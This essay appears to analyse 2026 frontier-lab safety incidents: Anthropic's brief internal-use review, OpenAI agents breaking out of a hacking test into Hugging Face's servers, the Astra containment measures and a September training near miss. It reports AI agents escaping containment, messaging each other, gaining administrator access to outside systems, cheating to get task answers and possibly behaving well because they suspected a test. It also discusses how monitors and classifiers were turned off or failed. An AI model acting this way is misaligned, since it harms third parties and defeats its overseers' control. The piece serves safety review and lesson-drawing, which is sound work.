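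A review before internal use is clearly better than none, and this one addressed the right risk. But one day is too short to find rare behaviour. Even if 1,000 test runs had produced no serious incidents, the true rate could still have been as high as about 300 in 100,000 sessions. In about 29% of conversations in Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests, the model also considered the possibility that it was being tested, so some of its good behaviour may have been a response to the test.

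Anthropic (2026) published its fuller assessment, a report on the model's alignment risks, on 7 April, six weeks after staff started using the model. Three days later the company revised the report to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Anyone who had relied on the monitoring to justify internal use would have had less evidence than the first version implied. Anthropic later introduced a 14-day waiting period for capability research, which gives its staff considerably more time but covers fewer uses.

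### The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype of similar size that the company never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the prototype to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. This training made it more likely to keep attacking a barrier and to share what it found. A developer that set containment by comparing the two models' sizes would have missed this risk.

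OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated in its first public statement, on 21 July. The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software and was connected to the outside. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests and did not run its reasoning monitors on these tests.

Staff had several chances to stop before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

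| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was leaving messages for others and reaching the internet | The team that noticed did not make its significance clear to the leaders who later handled the July failure |
| 27 June | A security alert led back to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An intruder had gained administrator control of the shared service | Responders took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
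| 7 July | Responders had closed the known routes | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led to evidence matching Hugging Face's | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The decision to resume on 7 July looks like the worst of these. By then OpenAI had direct evidence that its containment had failed, and it spent only two days on repairs. The repairs dealt with the weaknesses staff had found but did not establish whether the agents could find others, and the agents were communicating again within a day. It would have been safer to have a capable model attack the repaired service first, or to run the tests without any shared service.

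The agents then went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The intrusion lasted until 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until a week later, after Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it.

The tests did not produce a useful measurement. OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning and found that most had already obtained the answers to their tasks by cheating. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answers. The attacks on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

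OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. Four days later it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had only just identified. To be sure it has stopped a model, a developer needs to know where every copy is running.

#### Would the production safeguards have prevented it?

In its August technical report, OpenAI concluded that its production safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. On 1 September it said, based on retrospective testing, that they would also have prevented the incident.

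This finding is less helpful than it seems, because the production classifiers would also have flagged the hacking tasks in the test. Leaving the classifiers on would have prevented the break-in largely by preventing the test, and OpenAI would not have learned what the models could do.

The automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers customers would have been a more useful safeguard. It is a second model that checks actions requiring extra permissions and can block them. In early experiments, OpenAI tried it on samples from the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. A reviewer like this could let a model attack its practice target while blocking attacks on anything else. It would need a clear list of permitted targets, and testers would have to check that it did not block legitimate solutions.

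The evidence also comes from replaying a known incident. The safeguards would probably have stopped this sequence of events, but they might not have contained the same agents indefinitely.

Meta and Anthropic also had problems in the same period. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that a model under development at Meta hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the model's environment incorrectly. Anthropic told Axios in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, although its own models had recently gained access to other companies' systems during tests.

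### Astra, August 2026

By early August, OpenAI had strong reasons to be cautious about its next model, Astra. Astra came from the same family as the model that had given itself administrator access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July, although OpenAI had trained the two differently after pretraining. Then, over a few days, new evaluations showed a large advance in Astra's coding and hacking abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. It had assessed all previous models as High or below.

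OpenAI had already started to tighten its research environment after the Hugging Face break-in. It now added stricter isolation, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent. Staff had to pause any activity involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers, whose environments could be less secure than its own.

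OpenAI paused several kinds of work for different lengths of time. Fortune (2026) reported that the two-week pause in reinforcement learning was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. On 18 August OpenAI said that many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to safer environments. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

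On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also found two previously unknown flaws while attempting a benchmark that required only known ones.

The precaution was therefore correct. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it could have run a Critical model for another 25 days with containment designed for a weaker one. It also sensibly strengthened containment before gathering the more revealing evidence. This is the clearest case of a developer avoiding a real danger by treating "cannot rule out" as "yes".

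But the precaution came late in Astra's development. The training OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face break-in included some for Astra, so earlier versions existed before the company finished strengthening its environment. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the break-in. Nobody can be sure how capable those earlier versions were. A forecast of a substantial chance of Critical capability could have triggered the stronger containment before training reached that stage.

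The restart raises a similar difficulty because the large run was meant to produce future versions of Astra. The containment had to hold a model more capable than the one OpenAI had just tested. Confirming that the current version was Critical could not establish that the environment would contain the next one.

### The pause of September 2026

A little over three weeks after the restart, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI already knew that its strongest models could find and exploit unknown flaws, and it had strengthened its research environment.

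Even so, the job kept running for about two and a half hours after staff started investigating an alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied, staff missed it by about two hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through its systems in less than 13 hours, so a two-hour delay could matter a great deal.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, before it had evidence of serious harm. The access in this near miss was limited, but the company responded much more strongly than it had in July, when it resumed testing two days after finding a serious breach. Pausing after a near miss delays work, but it gives staff time to look for related weaknesses as well as the one they know about.

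OpenAI cut off live internet access for frontier training and introduced the automatic stop only after this second failure, although it could have made both changes in August.

### Which errors occurred, and what would have caught them

The cases went wrong in different ways, so a single improvement would not have prevented all the errors.

| Case | Likely error | Earlier step that could have caught it |
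|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Protections possibly stricter than necessary | A laboratory trial, started months earlier |
| ChatGPT agent | Protections against misuse possibly stricter than necessary | A laboratory trial that included the agent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Broad staff access after too short a review | Longer tests, with access widened gradually |
| Hugging Face | Containment too loose, and tests resumed after it had failed | Checkpoint tests for probing, and a firm stop rule |
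| Astra | Strict containment introduced late in development | A forecast made before training, with a safety margin |
| September pause | Containment still too loose, and a slow stop | Attacks on the training environment, and an automatic stop |

Better forecasts would have helped most with Astra, because OpenAI could have prepared the environment and written its Critical standard while the model was still weaker. Anthropic did something like this with ASL-3, so it could apply the protections as soon as it became unsure about Opus 4.

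A forecast would have done much less to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because by 27 June OpenAI's agents were already defeating their containment. A firm stop rule would have ended the tests that day, and testing checkpoints for probing could have given an earlier warning.

The September case is more troubling because OpenAI had already learned from the July one and had better monitoring and a written time limit, but the model still got out and kept running. The stronger safeguards reduced the harm, but staff hesitated when the rule depended on their judgment.

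The errors also had very different consequences. If Anthropic and OpenAI were too cautious in 2025, they blocked some harmless questions and spent money on protections that they soon needed anyway. Containment that was too loose in July 2026 let OpenAI's agents into another company's systems, and the company then had to stop much of its own research. Ending the hacking tests on 27 June would have been far less damaging, even if the alert had turned out to be harmless.

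These cases don't establish how often developers make each kind of error, because they became public when a company announced a precaution or something went wrong. A model that ran with weak containment and happened to cause no harm may leave no public record, and its developer may never learn how close it came to causing harm. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI understood that its models were responsible. If the agents had chosen a target that monitored its systems less closely, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn that its containment had failed.
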